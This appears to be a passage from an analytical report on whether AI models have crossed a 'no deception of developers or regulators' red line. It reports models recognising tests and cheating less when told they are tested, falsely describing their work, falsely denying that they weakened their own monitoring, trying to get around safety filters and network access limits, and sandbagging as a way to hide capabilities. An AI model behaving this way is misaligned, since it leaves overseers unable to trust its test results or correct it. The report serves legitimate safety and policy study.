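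The law closest to the deception clause is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law a week after the launch of the Global Call. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

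SB 53 resembles the Beijing clause in treating the developer as a possible victim of its own model, which is unusual in legislation. But it requires a report and does not ban the model. It applies only when a model has deceived its developer, whereas the Beijing clause forbids the ability to do so. SB 53 does not list deception of a regulator as a reportable incident.

Sandbagging is a borderline case. If a model deliberately failed an ordinary test of its cyberattack skills, the exclusion wouldn't apply, because the test wasn't designed to provoke deception. But a lawyer could still dispute whether a capability test is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". More basically, a company can report only the deceptions it has discovered, so any that succeeded would go unreported.

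The Californian law covers more than the clause in one respect, because it separately forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. It therefore applies to a company that hides a bad result from the authorities. The law does not mention the Beijing statement, and nothing in the public record shows that the drafters used it.

### Governments in 2026

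The scientists' 2025 meeting in Shanghai concentrated on deception, but when they met in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, they wrote about people who misuse AI. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), does not contain the terms "red lines" or "deception". Its signatories predicted that people outside government with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow. Loss of control over AI systems appears only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

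The London text keeps two of the Beijing red lines, on weapons and cyberattacks, in altered form. In Beijing the scientists had wanted no AI system to be able to carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, but in London they were mainly concerned with human attackers using such systems. They said they made the change because the potential for harm was "currently most acute" in cyberattacks.

The London signatories' remedies still depend on test results that models have not distorted. The signatories wanted governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted these thresholds put into a legal compact instead of left to voluntary promises. The statement also calls for governments to build evaluation capacity, which would make them better able to notice a model that had misled its developer, though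 the scientists recommended it for other reasons.

No government is known to have adopted the deception clause, either in the Beijing wording or in its own. Chinese president Xi Jinping spoke in July 2026 about loss of control over AI, which the clause is meant to help prevent, but a government can take that danger seriously without accepting this particular rule. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to set up a government dialogue on AI, four months before the scientists met in Beijing, as the Financial Times noted at the time. Contacts between Washington and Beijing on AI have not led to any published rule against models that mislead their developers or regulators.

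## Have AI systems crossed the line since?

No public case clearly meets every part of the deception clause. Developers and outside testers have found models that lie about their work, recognise tests and change their behaviour when they know they are being tested. But none of these findings shows a model consistently misleading its developer or a regulator about replication, power seeking, weapons or cyberattacks. The clause bans the ability to do so, and it is harder to tell whether a model already has that ability.

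### The scientists' own view in 2025

Sixteen months after the Beijing meeting, the scientists held a dialogue on AI deception in Shanghai, from 22 to 25 July 2025. They wrote in their statement that some systems already had both the "capability and propensity" to undermine their developers' attempts to keep them safe and under control. According to IDAIS, they supported this with several examples and case studies.

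Earlier IDAIS statements had described such risks as largely in the future, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the change as a sign of greater urgency. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement, so this is partly an insider's interpretation.

The Shanghai signatories did not quite say that a system had crossed the Beijing line. Undermining safety efforts is a broader charge than deception, since a model that openly switched off a monitor would weaken its developer's control without misleading anyone. The signatories were more cautious about deception itself, citing "increasing evidence suggesting that advanced future AI systems may deceive humans". The organisers' summary is slightly stronger, referring to "emerging empirical evidence of deception".

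Twelve of the 24 people who signed in Beijing signed again in Shanghai, where there were 32 signatories. The twelve include Hinton and all four founders of the series. Those who didn't sign again include Zeng Yi, the three BAAI leaders, and the two signatories from Zhipu AI and ByteDance. Their absence probably reflects the guest list more than their opinions, since BAAI had been the local partner in Beijing and the two Shanghai institutions supplied several of the names this time. The newcomers included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank with an important role in evaluating AI safety and setting standards. People like these might have to test models for deception if China ever enforced a rule against it.

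The signatories also called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. These lines would ban actions by AI, which an inspector could check for more easily than the ability that the deception clause bans.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory also tried to set testable lines that month. Its risk framework, written with Concordia AI, sets early warning indicators and red lines for several dangers, including "strategic deception and scheming", and a companion report gives results from testing 18 leading models against them. These tests are informative only if models behave the same way in them as they would elsewhere, and developers have found it increasingly hard to assume that they do.

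### Models that recognise tests

In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish the full results of one set of tests on its Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The tests placed the model in extreme invented situations to see whether it would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model often said it thought it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it suspected this in many other cases without saying so. Anthropic wrote in the model's safety report that it did not trust the tests to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

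This did not breach the clause, because Anthropic did not form a false belief about its model. It noticed that the test had stopped working and set the results aside. The company lost a source of information, but the clause covers only misunderstanding.

Evaluation awareness continued to rise in 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicions that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models. That month, Anthropic also described the rates of evaluation awareness in the more capable Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". Unspoken awareness is more troublesome because a developer can't find it by reading what the model writes and has to examine the model's internal workings.

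Anthropic measured how often Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, made choices connected to a belief that it was in a test. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the belief to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures appear in the model's safety report and in a critique of it, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

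These figures show that the suspicion often affects what the model does, but not in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual and look safer than it is, or it might conclude that nothing real is at stake, take risks it would otherwise avoid, and look more dangerous than it is. The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. cheema also argues that unclear wording and incomplete disclosure leave even the prevalence uncertain. Without an estimate of the effect, nobody can use the 43% to calculate how much the tests overstate or understate the model's danger, which is the error the clause concerns.

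An outside experiment published the same week gives a hint about the direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

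Testing Fable 5.2 only with the extra sentence would therefore have underestimated its tendency to cheat on this task by a factor of almost five. The result is tentative, as peralice emphasised, because it came from a couple of days' work and the experimenter deliberately chose a change of wording that had been revealing in earlier research. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with known flaws, so it was not honest in every situation that resembled a test.

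The experiment doesn't closely match the clause, because the tester was neither the model's designer nor a regulator, and taking shortcuts in a programming task isn't one of the four dangers. It matters mainly as evidence of an ability that a model could use to hide something worse.

The same research also found a plainer case of deception. Fable 5.2 falsely described some of its solutions, claiming to have used numbers that differed slightly from those in its code, but enough to change what the solutions did. At first peralice only skimmed the results and believed the model, thinking that the automatic graders had wrongly marked honest work as cheating. A closer look showed that the graders were right. The model had therefore misled a human examiner for a while, and a developer with thousands of warnings to review might not look closely enough to notice the deception.

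### Sandbagging and the incidents of 2026

Sandbagging would be a more direct breach, because a model that sandbags hides an ability. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sandbagging when monitoring Claude Opus 5 inside the company. It had occasionally caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to gain illegitimate access to a service. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic judged that the model had been trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal.

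The two results don't deserve equal confidence. A monitor can look for attempts to get through a network restriction, but sandbagging may produce nothing except a poor answer, and every model gives some poor answers without sandbagging. Finding no sandbagging is modest evidence that it was rare, but weaker evidence than finding no attempted break-ins would be that those were rare.

By September, Anthropic had become less confident about its models in general. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The two models also had the strongest cyber capabilities of any the company had released.

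This is closer to what the clause covers, because cyberattacks are one of the four dangers and Anthropic had become less confident that its models could be trusted. But a company can revise an estimate without having been deceived, and Anthropic did not attribute its earlier, more optimistic rating to a model misleading it.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. The next month, according to ABC News, OpenAI described an agent that had falsely denied weakening its own monitoring. The first case is evidence that testing can stop a release. The second would fall under the deception clause only if weakening the monitoring counted as power seeking. One could argue that it does, since an agent with less supervision has more freedom to act, but the Beijing statement forbids only an undue increase in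 "power and influence". A single false denial, which OpenAI discovered, would also not be consistent deception.

An OpenAI agent's behavior in July fits part of the clause better because, according to the United Nations panel, the agent deceived its evaluators. But it was covering up cheating, and cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. The clause was presumably aimed more at models that look less capable than they are. This deception was also discovered.

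### The case that a model has crossed the line

The best argument for a breach rests on the words "be able to". If the clause bans an ability, a breach doesn't require proof that a regulator was deceived. Claude Fable 5.2 can distinguish at least some tests from other situations, and its behaviour changed sharply when it was told that it was being tested. It can also describe its own work falsely and mislead someone who only skims the results. Someone could reasonably suspect that it could also use these abilities to hide its skill at cyberattacks.

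That inference may be right, but it doesn't account for how much harder it is to look incapable of a cyberattack than to look well behaved in a test. A model can look well behaved just by not cheating, but to look incapable it has to fail believably and keep failing whenever the developer changes the test. A few successes would give it away, as they would in the earlier example of a model that succeeds in five rounds out of 50. None of the findings on Fable 5.2 shows that it can keep this up.

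The argument also depends on who is being misled. Anthropic can examine its model's internal states, which most outside testers cannot do, so a model might fool a government inspector but not its developer. The clause would count that as a breach. Regulators are therefore more likely to be misled than developers, but all the findings above come from developers or outside testers. A regulator that relied on a company's test scores would be unlikely to notice a deception that the company had missed.

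### The case that no model has

Every deception described above is known because somebody caught it. On one view, this is how oversight should work. Anthropic discarded test results it could not trust, and OpenAI held back a model that had tested badly. A developer who knows that its model recognises tests can allow for that when it interprets the scores. It may still be unsure how dangerous the model is, but it has not misunderstood the danger.

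The red line's requirement of consistency also supports this view. Mythos 5.2's suspicions affected its choices in fewer than half of the audit transcripts, and nobody has shown that those choices caused Anthropic to misjudge any of the four dangers. The false denial and the July cover-up were individual incidents.

This reasoning has a weakness, because a company can't infer much about how many deceptions it missed from how many it caught. Ten caught deceptions might be ten out of eleven or ten out of a thousand. A model that successfully deceived its developer would produce much the same reassuring test results as a safe model. The public record might therefore look as it does now even if some model had already crossed the line.

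Companies could get a rough idea of how much their tests miss by running red-team exercises in which a model hides a skill on request. Evidence might also emerge after release, if people found a model doing something it had apparently been unable to do in tests. Somebody would still have to rule out poor tests and show that the model had held back.

The Beijing signatories placed the burden of proof on developers, so the absence of a proven breach does not satisfy them. Anthropic would find that burden harder to meet, because its figures on evaluation awareness cast doubt on the tests it would have to rely on.

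A developer can also misjudge a model that has deceived nobody. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remained low, but objected to its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached one of its thresholds for autonomy. A few days earlier, the evaluation organisation METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The dispute concerns self-improvement, one of the four red lines that precede deception in the statement, and is about how to interpret evidence that both sides can see. Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic's decisions about such thresholds come down to "vibes", though usually good ones. If so, a deceptive model might need to falsify only a few results to tip a close decision.
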